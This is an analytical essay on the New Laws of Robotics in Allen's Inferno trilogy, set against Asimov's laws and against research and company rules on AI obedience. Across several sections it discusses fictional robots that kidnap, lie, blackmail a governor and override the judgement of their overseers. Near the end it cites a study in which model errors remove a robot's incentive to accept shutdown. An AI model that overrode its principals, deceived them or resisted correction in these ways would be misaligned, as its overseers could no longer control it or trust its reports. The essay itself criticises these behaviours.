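Prospero's excuse is that if Beddle stays where he is, he will be killed by a comet that Lentrall, Kresh and the engineers and pilots are moving. Prospero only fails to take Beddle out of its way, which a New Law robot is allowed to do. Caliban follows this reasoning and calls Prospero mad, but he doesn't refute it, which is fairly easy to do. Beddle is under the comet because Prospero acted, by drugging him and carrying him there. Someone who ties a man to a railway line cannot blame the train driver for his death. Prospero's excuse is also weaker than the one available to Calvin's robot, which may have meant to catch the weight when it let go, because Prospero brought Beddle there knowing that the comet was coming and meaning him to die.

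If Beddle walked through the beams, he would set off the bomb himself, knowing what it would do, and it is the bomb he had brought to destroy Valhalla. But Prospero wired it up. If a householder rigs a shotgun to fire when the door opens, most people would say that he shot the burglar, even though the burglar opened the door. Prospero can answer that the beams are plainly visible and Beddle knows about them, so they confine him rather than ambush him. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't help Prospero, because the beams confine Beddle in the path of a comet.

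Prospero's two defences are less convincing together than separately. Whether Beddle stays or leaves, Prospero can call it a choice only because the other option was open. But Prospero arranged for both options to end in Beddle's death and left him no others.

Caliban points out that even if Kresh gave in and diverted the comet, Prospero would have to let Beddle die, since Beddle would talk. Allen doesn't say how Prospero would do this without the comet. The obvious method would be to leave Beddle behind the beams and stop bringing him food. Prospero's reading of the law would permit that too, because failing to feed a prisoner is an omission. A reading that allows a robot to starve its own captive is clearly mistaken.

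Self-defence would be a more respectable argument, since Beddle had set out to exterminate the New Law robots. But by this time Prospero has the bomb, and the city is nearly empty and about to be destroyed anyway, so holding Beddle there protects nobody in it.

Prospero's behaviour suggests that he doesn't quite believe what he says. He denies having planned a man's death, and a moment later he complains that planning and conspiring are all he can do. His fingers twitch, he nearly loses his balance and he stammers over the word "kill". Allen attributes this to the strain of Prospero's interpretation of the law. If the law in his brain meant no more than he claims, there would be no strain. His attempt to kill Beddle appears to conflict with the law enough to cause these symptoms, but not enough to stop him.

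The remaining ban on injuring humans still restrains Prospero. He has a gun on his desk and has already shot the five robots from the aircar and four New Law robots who might have interfered, but he cannot use it on Beddle. He has to build an elaborate trap and wait, and when Caliban arrives, Prospero begs him to shoot Beddle. A robot with no such ban could have killed Beddle in the aircar. The delay gives Caliban time to save Beddle by killing Prospero.

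### The ransom note

Caliban identifies the kidnapper while in a jail cell. He has turned himself in to Devray because he expects people to blame him, the No Law robot, for any crime. The kidnapper has left a clumsily written message, full of abbreviations, at the aircar. It demands that the authorities stop the comet and pay half a million in Trader Demand Notes, a Settler currency, into a numbered account, or Beddle will die.

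Devray freezes almost every outgoing bank transfer on the planet for under three minutes, pays the ransom, and traces it through the numbered account into one belonging to Gildern, Beddle's deputy. He concludes that someone is framing Gildern, because a professional thief of secrets would have hidden the trail better. Devray arrests him anyway so that the real culprit will relax. That puts Gildern and Fiyle in the cells beside Caliban, and the three of them go over the case.

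Fiyle is puzzled that the note asks for a political concession and for money, since kidnappers normally want one or the other. He also mentions that someone shot the robots from the aircar in the back of the head at close range, like an execution, and must therefore have hated them. This makes Caliban think of Prospero, who regards Three-Law robots as willing slaves. Caliban then sees that the odd pair of demands suits one suspect however the authorities respond:

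| Response to the note | What Prospero gains |
|---|---|
| They pay the money | Gildern and the Ironheads are disgraced |
| They divert the comet | Valhalla survives, at the planet's expense |
| They refuse both | Beddle dies and the Ironheads are weakened |

He asks Fiyle for the exact words. The last line says that Beddle will die, but not that anyone will kill him. When Caliban confronts Prospero, he says this line made him certain, because a New Law robot could not have written a threat to commit murder.

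The line "or he dies" would be weak evidence by itself. A human kidnapper might also write it, especially one who was saving space by leaving letters out of Beddle's name. It is convincing only because Caliban already has a suspect who gains from every outcome and hates Three-Law robots. Most of his case would hold even if the wording had an innocent explanation.

Writing a threat injures nobody, so on Prospero's narrow reading of the New First Law he should have been free to write that he would kill Beddle. If he couldn't, the law in his brain covers more than physical injury. It changed the verb in the ransom note but did not prevent the kidnapping.

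### A limited duty to rescue

Leving's change carries a risk, but it also lets robots respect people's choices to do risky things. An article on the robotics website Robohub gives the example of an elderly person who wants to go for a steep walk. A robot that stood aside would break Asimov's First Law, but the article argues that a competent adult's decision deserves respect as long as it leads only to minor injury. This means neither stopping the walker nor informing on them. The physicists at Hyper Base would agree, and so, presumably, would anyone on Inferno who wanted to learn to do something dangerous.

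This argument supports a much smaller change than the one Leving made. It covers risks that people choose, but Beddle did not choose to be in the comet's path, and he is begging to be let out. A law could let robots leave the walker alone and still require them to help Beddle, and the gravitonic brain left Leving free to write such a law.

A limited duty to rescue might require a robot to save people from death or serious injury if they want help and the rescue would not endanger others. The last condition is there so that a robot in Donald's position could keep quiet. His alarm about Beddle silenced Unit Dee and sent more than five hundred search parties towards the impact zone.

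Unfortunately, Prospero would also use this condition. While Beddle is alive, he is a danger to every New Law robot on the planet, and Prospero already defends shooting his own followers as the greatest good for the greatest number. If "others" means only humans, he loses that argument, but he could still say that Beddle is a danger to humans as well. Prospero can persuade himself that a kidnapping is an omission, so he would not find it difficult to believe this too.

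A narrower rule looks more promising. It would require a robot to prevent harm from any danger it had created, unless the person had accepted the danger. English criminal law has a similar rule. A stranger usually has no duty to rescue a drowning man, but the courts convicted a squatter of arson after he woke to find that his cigarette had set the mattress smouldering and moved to another room. Under the narrower rule, Calvin's robot would have to catch the weight even if it had changed its mind, and Prospero would have to get Beddle out. The robots at Hyper Base could leave the physicists alone, because the robots had not switched on the gamma rays.

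The rule would not help a man whom no robot had endangered, and Leving might accept that, since humans on Inferno are supposed to start looking after each other. It would also have the same problem as her own law. Under Leving's law, Unit Dee could not have sent fragments of the comet towards a place where a man might be trapped, but she could have let the whole comet fall unguided. Robots need some duty to prevent harm if they are to have a reason to choose the smaller harm.

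Any such duty depends on the robot applying it honestly, and by the end Prospero is hardly capable of that. Still, a duty to undo the dangers he had created would have left him less to argue about, because he could dispute who was responsible for the comet but knew that he had wheeled Beddle into Valhalla himself.

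## The New Second Law: cooperation in place of obedience

Leving's small change to the wording of the Second Law, from obeying people's orders to cooperating with people, makes it harder to tell whether a robot has followed the law. An order comes from one person at one moment, and anyone can check afterwards whether the robot carried it out. Leving's law doesn't define cooperation, which has no comparable test.

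Obedience means that a human's order determines what the robot does, while cooperation means that the robot pursues an aim it shares with a human and decides for itself how to achieve it. These definitions are an interpretation of the two laws, not Allen's wording.

### What an obedient robot can already do

Obedience is less mechanical than this suggests. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, examined Asimov's stories to see whether the laws could control real machines, and found that the Second Law needs a lot of judgement to work at all. A robot has to tell an order from a casual request, and decide which instruction comes first when two people give it inconsistent ones. It can generally ask what an order means. Clarke adds that a robot may need to recognise foolish or illegal orders and decline them, or at least question them.

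That last suggestion goes beyond the text. The Second Law excuses a robot from an order only when obeying would break the First Law, and many foolish orders harm no one. Clarke was drawing on one of Asimov's characters, who asks whether a robot must obey a child, a criminal, or a decent and intelligent man who knows nothing about the job. Under the Second Law it clearly must, and Asimov was evidently uneasy with that.

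Clarke also describes a story in which somebody orders a robot to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". The robot is much stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and ruins the controls of an important experiment. A cooperating robot ought to avoid this mistake, because it would ask what the pulling was for. An obedient robot with a better grasp of language would avoid it too, because it would understand that "firmly" was not an order to wreck the equipment.

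An obedient robot that was clever enough to understand people could give them much of what they might want from cooperation. The two laws lead to different behavior only when the robot fully understands an order, thinks it is a bad one, and the human insists.

### Finishing a flawed channel

Suppose a foreman on a terraforming site orders a robot to finish an irrigation channel by evening. The robot sees that the bed slopes the wrong way about halfway along, so the water will collect there and never reach the fields.

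A Three-Law robot may point this out and ask whether the foreman means it. Kaelor does this to Lentrall throughout the comet simulations while continuing to help him. If the foreman tells the robot to dig anyway, it can refuse only under the First Law. If the water would flood an occupied house, the robot must refuse, and the inaction clause would also oblige it to stop anybody else from digging.

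A New Law robot must first consider what the channel is for. The foreman most likely wants water in the fields, in which case the robot might correct the slope, suggest another route, or dig everything except the bad stretch until the two of them have discussed it. But he might instead want to measure how fast standing water soaks into the soil, and correcting the slope would spoil his test. Or he might only want something that looks finished when an inspector arrives in the morning. The robot can't serve that aim without helping to fool the inspector, who is also a human with whom it must cooperate.

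| Situation | Three-Law robot | New Law robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot notices the fault | May point it out | Should point it out, since the foreman's aim depends on it |
| The foreman repeats the order and gives no reason | Digs | May ask for the reason before it digs |
| The robot knows a better route | May suggest it | May suggest it, and may take it if the foreman has left the route open |
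| The foreman explains himself and still wants the flawed channel | Digs | Unclear |
| The finished channel would flood an occupied house | Refuses, and tries to stop others from digging | Refuses, but need not stop others |

The fourth row matters most. In the narration of *Inferno*, New Law robots "were not required to obey the commands of a human". This counts against reading "cooperate" to mean that the robot argues its case and then gives way. That reading would make the New Second Law obedience plus a right to argue, and Kaelor already argues a great deal.

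At the other extreme, the robot might refuse to work until the foreman persuades it. "Must cooperate" would then require very little of the robot, since it could refuse any job that needs its labour by finding fault with the proposal.

The most natural reading lies between these two. A carpenter who thinks a client's staircase is dangerous may decline to build it, but he doesn't saw through the one somebody else builds. He is still cooperating in some sense if he explains what is wrong and does the rest of the job. Likewise, the robot may refuse to dig the bad stretch of the channel, but it may not sabotage the foreman's work. It must also be open about what it is doing, because a foreman who thinks the channel is finished won't know to find another digger. None of this is stated in Leving's law, but it seems to be what a reasonable person would expect from someone who had promised to cooperate.

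Replacing obedience with cooperation would help with the silliest orders in Leving's lecture. The robot that stands underwater holding a sailboat's anchor line is there to keep the boat from drifting, and it could do that just as well by tying the line to a rock and climbing back aboard. The woman with the toothbrush is a harder case. If she only wants clean teeth, the robot can put the brush in a glass between brushings and do something else. If she wants a robot to hold her toothbrush, then cooperating means standing there, and Leving's complaint about dependence still applies.

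### Which humans, and whose aims

Leving's law requires robots to cooperate with "human beings" but doesn't specify which ones. This is a practical difficulty on the island of Purgatory, where the New Law robots of *Inferno* live and three police forces get in each other's way. The governor's Rangers guard his residence, the Settler Security Service polices the land around it, and Kresh takes over the murder scene even though his authority ends at the edge of Hades. If a Ranger and a Settler officer each want a robot to help search the same shed and keep the other officer out, the law doesn't determine whom the robot should help.

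Asimov's robots also face conflicting orders, as Clarke points out, but a robot can compare orders by their urgency, the speaker's authority, and how forcefully they were given. Aims are harder to compare because people often haven't stated them, and a single person may hold several that conflict. A citizen of Inferno presumably wants the planet to survive and also wants his valet back from the terraforming project. A robot trying to cooperate with him would have to decide which he wants more, and he may not have decided himself.

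An obvious repair is to let the robot prefer the people who deserve it, but a robot that chooses whom to serve on merit and has a high opinion of robots will eventually choose robots. Asimov tried something like this repair for the Second Law in "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him", where robots come to hold that they must obey a person "fit by mind, character, and knowledge" to give the order. As Clarke recounts, one of them then disregards "shape and form" when it judges between human beings, and concludes that its companion robot is a human more fit than the others. By the end, the two robots regard themselves as the only true humans.

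Leving's wording avoids this, since it covers all human beings, not only the fit ones. But it gives a robot no reason to favour the owner of a laboratory over somebody who has wandered in. The attack on Leving at the start of *Caliban* shows why that could matter. Her service robots were not there to help because somebody had ordered them to the far wing and told them to keep quiet about it, as had happened before. Daabor 5132 was there to raise the alarm only because it had been away on an errand when the order came.

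The New Second Law would have made the robots harder to abuse, since robots that had to cooperate would probably have asked why they should leave and whether Leving knew. But a plausible reason was available. One of the scientists was using a bed in the laboratory for a secret affair, and wanting to be alone with someone is a respectable aim. Cooperative robots might well have gone to the far wing and kept quiet out of tact, and Leving would still have been lying on the floor with nobody near her.

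### The crews who want 100 per cent

The novels test cooperation on ordinary work mainly on Purgatory, where the New Law robots help repair the climate. Governor Grieg thinks they aren't working out well. According to TV Tropes, the novel suggests a reason in one scene, where a group of the robots spends too long looking for a perfect solution when a workable one would do, and one robot is upset that they might have to settle for 99.5% efficiency when they could have 100%.

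How bad this is depends on what else the crew could be doing. Suppose it takes ten days to bring one site to 99.5%, and plenty of similar sites are waiting. Finishing the last half per cent is then worthwhile only if it takes less than about an hour and a quarter. If it takes an extra day, then after 110 days the crew has ten perfect sites instead of eleven nearly perfect ones. (The percentages come from the novel, but the times are invented.) Grieg has good reason to be impatient, because the planet is going to freeze.

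The robots could fairly reply, however, that the people who first terraformed Inferno also settled for something workable, which is why the planet is in trouble. Small errors in a climate can grow, unlike small errors in a wall, and half a per cent may be worth pursuing at a site on which the others depend. A Three-Law crew would have stopped when told to, but it would have stopped just as readily in the earlier case, when stopping was a disaster.

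The scene does expose a weakness in the idea that humans and robots share the aim while the robots judge the means. Deciding when a job is "good enough" fits neither side of that division. The decision comes up in the middle of the work and looks technical, but it depends on how much one wants this job done compared with the next one, which is a question about aims. A New Law crew can be entirely devoted to the humans' purpose and still take this decision away from them.

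Still, the robot complains, but nothing in the scene amounts to a refusal. Its objection that the crew might *have to* settle suggests that someone can make them settle, or that they expect to give in. It is also unclear how much of the trouble comes from the New Second Law. Grieg might have got the same perfectionism from gravitonic brains with the old laws, or from any skilled workers with no wages and no home to go to. Leving might also see a benefit in the arguments about efficiency, since they make the overseer think.

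### Fiyle's light

*Inferno* opens at night on Purgatory, where Prospero hands a case of money to Norlan Fiyle, who is to smuggle some of the other New Law robots off the island. Fiyle wants to count the money, so he gives Prospero a handlight and tells him to hold it.

Prospero is offended. Even Fiyle, who makes his living from New Law robots, has forgotten that they don't have to take orders, unless he is giving one deliberately to see what happens. Prospero suppresses the urge to protest and holds the light, because Fiyle could turn all of them in, and the standard punishment for a runaway robot is a blaster bolt between the eyes.

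Prospero and Fiyle both want the deal to go through, and Fiyle has his hands full, so Prospero holds the light. This is a plain case of cooperation, though anyone watching would have taken it for obedience. Two human smugglers would have done the same without noticing. Prospero takes the request as a command partly because Fiyle phrased it as one and partly because humans have spent his whole existence commanding robots, a habit Leving couldn't change by rewriting the law in his brain.

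The scene also shows how little the law may matter to someone in Prospero's position. He complies because he is afraid for his friends, and a robot with no laws would have had the same reason. To know whether New Law robots cooperate, one would have to see whether they do as people ask when they could safely refuse.

### A partner who can lie

Before he counts the money, Fiyle suggests that Prospero would be willing and able to lie and cheat if he had to. Prospero says yes. There is no point denying it, since everybody knows that New Law robots can lie, although the idea strikes even him as strange. (He does get some credit for candour here.)

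The ability to lie matters more under the new law than it would have under the old one. A foreman can see whether an obedient robot has carried out his order, but he leaves the means to a cooperating robot and so relies on its reports. If it tells him that the ground was too hard for the route he wanted, he has to believe it or go and dig himself. Inferno's people are in no condition to do that, so they need the truth from the first robots that aren't required to tell it.

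The old robots could also lie if given a strong enough order. Daabor 5132's colleagues, for example, were under orders to conceal that they had ever left their posts. But one could hope to find the person who ordered such a lie, whereas a New Law robot may have decided to lie on its own.

"Must cooperate" seems to rule out lying about the shared job, because a robot that deceives its partner about the job has replaced his judgement of the aim with its own. Lying to somebody with whom the robot has no common business looks more permissible. Leving could have added a requirement to be honest but didn't. Perhaps she thought partners should be able to keep things from each other, or perhaps the idea never occurred to her, since every robot she had worked with was honest by default.

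Being able to lie also has a disadvantage for New Law robots. When Caliban and Prospero truthfully confess that they tried to blackmail Grieg, Donald suspects them of admitting to a small crime to escape suspicion for his murder. He is prejudiced against both and wants them to be guilty, but his suspicion makes some sense, because a guilty robot that could lie might well say the same thing. An ordinary robot's denial would have been some evidence of innocence. Donald's lie-detecting sensors presumably aren't much use on a robot.

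### The blackmail of Governor Grieg

Prospero threatened to expose the many scandals connected with the terraforming project all at once unless Governor Grieg freed the New Law robots. One bidder for the control system was bribing officials, for example, and the leader of the rival bid was smuggling in Settler machines and passing the profits to the Ironheads. But every scandal involved one of Grieg's political enemies, so the threat didn't worry him at all.

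Prospero tries to blackmail Grieg into acting against his own aims. This isn't cooperation in any ordinary sense, because Prospero neither shares an aim with Grieg nor tries to persuade him of one. Yet the law in Prospero's brain evidently allows it, and he does it without the stammering and twitching he shows later, when he is trying to get Beddle killed.

One of his possible defences is that the law doesn't say which human beings a robot must cooperate with, and at the time he is cooperating closely with several, including Fiyle. This is a poor argument, because cooperating with some people doesn't mean cooperating with the people they are acting against. The defence is also awkward because some of the other smugglers in Fiyle's line of business were involved in Grieg's murder. If a robot can satisfy the New Second Law by working with whichever humans suit it, it can follow the law while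 helping the worst people on the planet.

A better defence is that Prospero offered Grieg a bargain, his silence in exchange for the robots' freedom. Bargains are a normal part of cooperation, and unlike most blackmailers, Prospero held damaging information about other people, not his victim. But the scandals were real, and the public had an interest in hearing about them. If Prospero owed cooperation to human beings in general, what he did wrong was offer to stay silent.

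Prospero also missed the cooperative course, which would have served him better. Grieg would have been glad of proof against his enemies, and Prospero could have presented it as a gift from the New Law robots, earning them the governor's gratitude. He failed because he never asked what Grieg wanted, which a robot required to cooperate ought to ask first. His mistake resembles that of the robot crews on Purgatory, who are also clever about means but careless about what the humans want.

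Dunn thought the vagueness so serious that the characters were wise to get rid of the New Law robots. *Isaac Asimov's Inferno by Roger MacBride Allen* describes the laws as deliberately ambiguous so that Allen could exploit them, as Asimov had done. Both can be right, since ambiguity that is useful for plots may still make a law bad to live under. In a remark that Clarke quotes, Asimov credited the Three Laws with just enough ambiguity to keep supplying him with stories.

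Asimov's laws also cause trouble, but mostly in unusual cases involving mind-readers, cyborgs or people in radiation fields. An everyday order, such as to fetch a chair, needs no interpretation. "Cooperate" is unclear even in everyday situations, such as when a foreman wants a channel and the robot thinks he is wrong about the slope. Leving would need to add something, such as rules for who may set the aim and who has the last word.

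### Obedience in real machines

Outside fiction, the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, who studies how people and machines work together, proposed replacements for all three of Asimov's laws in their 2009 paper *Beyond Asimov*. Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robots meets the highest standards of safety and ethics. Their second replaces obedience with a requirement that a robot "respond to humans as appropriate for their roles".

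This rule gives people different authority according to their roles, which Leving's law does not. At the irrigation channel, the foreman could change the route, the inspector could halt the work, and a passer-by could get the robot to move aside but couldn't redirect the digging. "Respond" also covers more than "obey" or "cooperate", because ignoring a stranger's instruction and telling him so is a response. But the rule depends on somebody having already assigned the roles. It would not help the robots on Purgatory, where three police forces disagree about who is in charge.

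Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell took up the remaining question, who should have the last word, in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their mathematical model, a person has preferences that the robot can't see. The person gives an order at each step, and the robot chooses what to do. The person isn't perfectly rational, so the orders are only evidence of the preferences. The usual way to write this is that the probability of an order *o* rises with its value to the person:

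P(*o*) ∝ exp(value of *o* / β)

Here β measures how error-prone the person is. When β is close to zero, the person nearly always orders the best thing, and as β grows the orders become more random. The obedient robot carries out each order as it comes. The other robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, and acts on the estimate.

A simplified case shows how the inferring robot does better. Suppose a foreman sends the robot down a northern or a southern route every morning. The same route is always better for his purposes, and he names it 80% of the time. He says north on four mornings and south on the fifth. The obedient robot then goes south. The inferring robot starts with even odds, and each "north" multiplies the odds that north is better by four, while each "south" divides them by four. After five mornings the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 for north, or about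 98%, so it goes north.

Milli and her co-authors proved that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers preferences in this way can always do better for that person than one that follows orders literally, but to do so it must sometimes disobey. They also found that some methods of inference lean more towards obedience than others.

The result supports Leving only if the robot has a sound model of the person. Suppose that a landslide has blocked the northern route on the fifth morning, and the robot's model doesn't account for landslides. The last order is then the only one that counts, but the robot treats it as a slip of the tongue. In simulations, Milli and her co-authors studied how performance falls when the robot's model omits something the person cares about or misjudges how rational the person is, and they looked at ways for a robot to detect that its model is wrong.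 They concluded that robots might decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience.

Later work has mostly supported the caution. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) uses a version of the same model to construct cases in which a mistake in the robot's understanding of human preferences removes its incentive to follow even an instruction to shut down. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020), by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, examines robots that are wrong about which options the person was choosing from, which is roughly the landslide case. Some of these errors did no harm on average, but others led the robot to believe the opposite of the truth. Like the crews on Purgatory, these robots aren't stupid, but a robot that overrides people because it thinks it knows what they want needs to be right about that, and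 it is a poor judge of whether it is.

AI companies now publish rules on the same point. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude ranks those Claude works for by trust, with Anthropic first, then businesses and users. Claude may refuse an instruction as a conscientious objector, even one from Anthropic, but it may not resist by lying or sabotage. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns and should then do it the user's way. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set up a similar chain of command, in which the company's rules outrank a developer's instructions, which outrank a user's. The model should follow the intent of an instruction as well as its wording, say so briefly when a request seems to work against the user's larger goals, and respect the user's final decision. When it declines, it should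 be open about doing so. Both companies have therefore filled in the blank row of the channel table in the foreman's favour, with exceptions for serious harm. Under either set of rules, a crew could tell Grieg that 99.5% wasn't good enough but would have to stop at that figure if he told it to.

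## The New Third and Fourth Laws: self-preservation and free choice

Under the Three Laws, a human can order a robot to destroy itself, because self-protection ranks last. In a recording on HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), Asimov explains that a robot must look after itself because "it's an expensive piece of equipment", so on his account the Third Law protects the owner's property. When the higher laws demand it, he says, the robot "must cheerfully go into self-destruction".

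Asimov thought the same rule applied to ordinary tools, which should stay intact unless their use or somebody's safety requires their destruction. A fuse, for instance, does its job by melting. Leving's version of the law does not require robots to accept being destroyed in use. A New Law robot must still accept destruction if it can survive only by injuring somebody, but it does not have to do so because it is ordered to.

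### Talking robots into suicide

The original Three Laws rank obedience above self-preservation, and the Settler gangs in *Caliban* exploit that ranking to destroy robots. A Three-Law robot cannot fight back, because the First Law protects its attackers, so shooting it takes no skill. According to TV Tropes, the gangs usually talk the robot into killing itself, which they find more challenging. The robot cannot perform its regular duties to its owner if it no longer exists, so the gang has to find an order or argument strong enough to override those duties.

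An order outranks the Third Law, so that law alone would hardly slow the gang down. The robot's main defence is therefore its owner's claim on it, and a robot with nothing to do that evening would presumably be the easiest victim.

The wording of the old laws suggests a second way to talk a robot into destroying itself. Leving argues that robots are ruining the people they serve. A Three-Law robot that believed her could conclude that its continued existence was letting humans come to harm, and the First Law would then override its owner's orders. The robots on Inferno evidently don't reach this conclusion by themselves, but many Settlers agree with Leving about the harm, and one of them could put the argument to a robot.

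Neither method should work on a New Law robot, because it doesn't have to obey humans or prevent harm to them. A gang could still claim to need its help with a task that required its destruction, but the robot could ask what the task was, and its duty to protect itself would count against agreeing.

Less drastic remedies were available. In the recording, Asimov has robots obey "qualified personnel", which would exclude a gang in the street, although the written Second Law covers orders from any human being. In his story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), the remedy is legal. Two young men decide to take apart a robot named Andrew for fun, and he could not resist if they ordered him firmly enough not to. A lawyer from the family Andrew serves rescues him and then campaigns successfully for a law against giving robots orders that would harm them.

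A law against destroying robots would restrain the Settler gang without changing the robot. Inferno would have trouble enforcing it, because the main witness would be the destroyed robot and the planet needs the Settlers' help. But such a law could allow a robot to be sacrificed for good reasons, while Leving's Third Law makes an exception only for the First Law.

### A valve on Purgatory

Suppose a pumping station on Purgatory is about to flood. A New Law robot could save it by closing a valve in a chamber full of scalding steam, but the steam would destroy the robot soon afterwards. The station is otherwise empty and nobody will get hurt if it floods, but it took a year to build. The engineer in charge asks the robot to go in.

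1. The New Second Law requires the robot to cooperate unless that conflicts with the First Law. Closing the valve injures nobody, so the exception doesn't apply.
2. The New Third Law requires the robot to protect itself unless that conflicts with the First Law. Staying outside injures nobody either, so this exception doesn't apply.
3. If the robot goes in, it breaks the Third Law. If it stays out, it breaks the Second.
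4. The Fourth Law lets the robot do as it likes only if it violates none of the others, and here it has no such option.

A Three-Law robot would go in, because its Third Law ranks below its duty to obey orders. Leving's robot has two duties of equal rank and cannot carry out both.

If the laws rank in numerical order, the robot would have to go into the steam, and Leving's change to the Third Law would have achieved nothing. If self-protection took priority over cooperation, a robot could refuse any job with some risk of destruction, and repairing a planet must involve many such jobs. Perhaps "cooperate" never includes dying for the other person's project. This reading is attractive because partners don't usually ask that of each other, but firefighters do cooperate at the risk of their lives. It also wouldn't tell the robot what to do if the steam had only a one-in-ten chance of destroying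 it.

The robot might also weigh the two duties by their strength, as Asimov's robots sometimes do. In "Runaround", a robot named Speedy is ordered to fetch selenium on Mercury, where, in Robohub's retelling, a toxic gas threatens to destroy him. Whenever he retreats, the danger lessens and he turns back to obey the order, so he goes round in circles.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the danger pushes Speedy away with a strength that rises from 0 far away to 10 at the selenium, and that a casual order pulls him forward with a strength of 6. He advances until the push is also 6 and stays at that distance. An urgent order with a strength of 12 would take him all the way to the selenium. Because the old laws rank obedience above self-preservation, a firm enough order should win.

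Under the New Laws, nobody knows which duty the robot would follow. The engineer could strengthen the case for cooperating by explaining what the station is worth, but the robot's duty to protect itself might be just as strong. Prospero's stammering over Beddle's death suggests that the laws in a gravitonic brain can also vary in strength, so a New Law robot might well pace outside the chamber while the station floods, and the trick that frees Speedy would not work on it.

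The simplest repair would be to let the robot decide whenever cooperation would probably destroy it. A human volunteer has that choice, and it would suit a set of laws that already lets robots do as they like. The comet plan in *Utopia* comes close to testing the problem because it requires the New Law robots to give up Valhalla, but nearly all of them leave in time, so they can cooperate and survive.

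### A duty to stay alive

In Asimov's story "Evidence" (1946), Susan Calvin compares the Three Laws with what people ordinarily expect of one another, and the Third Law with the expectation that they look after themselves. Leving's Third Law fits this comparison better than Asimov's, because passers-by can't order a person to die. But a New Law robot apparently may not risk its existence for somebody else, as a person may.

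Suppose a woman lies unconscious in a burning house, and a New Law robot outside wants to save her, although the fire would probably destroy it. The First Law doesn't require a rescue. The Third Law requires the robot to protect itself unless doing so would injure a human, and standing in the street injures nobody. The Fourth Law lets the robot follow its wishes only where the Third Law allows. So, read literally, the Laws require the robot to leave her there. If she wakes and calls for help, the Second Law also applies, and the robot is in the same position as the one outside the steam chamber.

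It seems unlikely that Leving intended this. She removed the duty to rescue so that people could take risks, and a robot that chooses to enter a burning house does nothing to make them helpless. Changing "must protect its own existence" to "may" would solve the problem, though a robot with no duty to protect itself might be careless with its own expensive body.

The New Third Law also places no obligation on humans. According to TV Tropes, some Spacers have started attacking New Law robots by the time of *Utopia*. The law lets a robot run away and ignore a shout to stand still. This helps against people who rely on orders, but it does little against someone with a blaster, because the robot still may not injure its attacker.

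Asimov saw danger in a robot that cared too much about its own survival. In "Robot Dreams" (1986), a robot dreams of a world where the only law is that a robot must protect its own existence, and Calvin immediately destroys him. Leving's robots are very different from those in the dream because they are still forbidden to injure humans. Prospero comes closer to them, because he uses a real threat to his people to argue his way around that ban.

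### Permission to do anything it likes

The New Fourth Law lets a robot do "anything it likes" within the other three laws, without requiring or forbidding anything. But the robot seems to have that freedom already. If it is safe, is injuring nobody and has nobody to cooperate with, the other laws don't stop it from spending the afternoon looking at the sea. A Three-Law robot without orders could do the same if nobody nearby was in danger.

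Georg Henrik von Wright's *Norm and Action* (1963) calls an act weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if an authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. Walking on the grass is weakly permitted in a park with no signs, and strongly permitted in a park with a sign inviting people to do so. Visitors may walk on the grass in both parks, but in the first they may not be sure whether the council forgot to put up a notice.

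An explicit permission can also affect how people interpret the rules around it. Some human on Inferno could always use help, and the planet is freezing, so a strict reading of "must cooperate" could take up all of a robot's time, and the Fourth Law would then never apply. Lawyers usually assume that every clause in a document has a purpose, which would mean that Leving expected cooperation to leave robots some time of their own. This argument is limited because the Fourth Law explicitly gives way to the Second, but it is a good reason to reject the strictest reading.

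The Fourth Law's permission is also very broad. The New Laws do not forbid a robot to harm other robots, and they require each robot to protect only itself. In *Utopia*, Prospero shoots nine of his robot followers. He defends this by appealing to the greatest good, but he could have cited the Fourth Law. Leving could more easily say that she never meant to allow such killings if she had merely left them out of the laws, instead of telling robots that they may do *anything* they like.

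The discussion so far treats the Fourth Law as something that a robot reads and interprets. But Asimov's laws are also forces in the robot's brain, and it isn't obvious what kind of force a permission would be. In chapter 11 of *Inferno*, according to *Isaac Asimov's Inferno by Roger MacBride Allen*, Donald argues that the law causes robots to create desires to use up their free time. A robot has to like something before it can do what it likes, so an idle New Law robot tries to develop a desire it can act on.

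Donald is hostile to the New Law robots, and his objection is weaker than it sounds. A man who takes up carpentry to fill his retirement still wants to make chairs. Donald's own wishes, such as keeping Kresh away from the controls of an aircar, come from the First Law, and he doesn't think any less of them for that. He has a better point if the desires cause trouble, because then Leving has given robots wants that nobody needed them to have.

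The reviewer suggests this may be why so many New Law robots are trying to leave Purgatory. It may be part of the reason, but it doesn't fit the wording of the laws well. Runaways risk execution, and the Fourth Law doesn't allow a robot to endanger itself for something it merely likes. A robot could justify the escape more easily under the Third Law, if it believed that staying among hostile humans was more dangerous. The robots who get away build a hidden city, which suggests safety mattered to them at least as much as free time.

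Robots can also develop likings without a Fourth Law. Andrew, the Three Laws robot in "The Bicentennial Man", carves wood and says that he enjoys it. But an order can interrupt him at any moment, so he has no assurance that he can go on carving. For a robot like him, replacing obedience with cooperation would matter more than permission to carve.

Blackwell's synopsis of *Utopia* contrasts the New Law robots, which it calls "freethinking beings", with domestic and industrial slaves. The phrase suits Prospero, but the Fourth Law concerns what robots may do, and Kaelor thinks quite freely under the old laws.

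The law's best justification may come from Leving's complaint about dependence on robots, though this is an inference from her argument, not a reason she gives. Robots with interests of their own would be unavailable fairly often, as hers was on the morning she could not dress herself, and their owners would have to learn to do things for themselves. To have this effect, the robots' hobbies need only take up time. Donald complains that the law makes robots fill their free time, but Leving could reply that this is what she wants.

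### Five situations

Neither kind of robot may injure a human who attacks it. Both can run, but a Three-Law robot must stop if the attacker tells it to, unless stopping would let a human come to harm. A New Law robot can keep running, and could presumably lock a door behind it, since that injures nobody.

The gangs' game already involves contradictory instructions, because the owner wants the robot back at work and the gang wants it destroyed. A Three-Law robot follows whichever instruction is stronger. A New Law robot has no such way to settle the conflict, as when rival police officers on Purgatory give it contradictory instructions.

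In the table, "novels" marks entries supported by events or statements in the trilogy, and "wording" marks entries inferred from the text of the laws.

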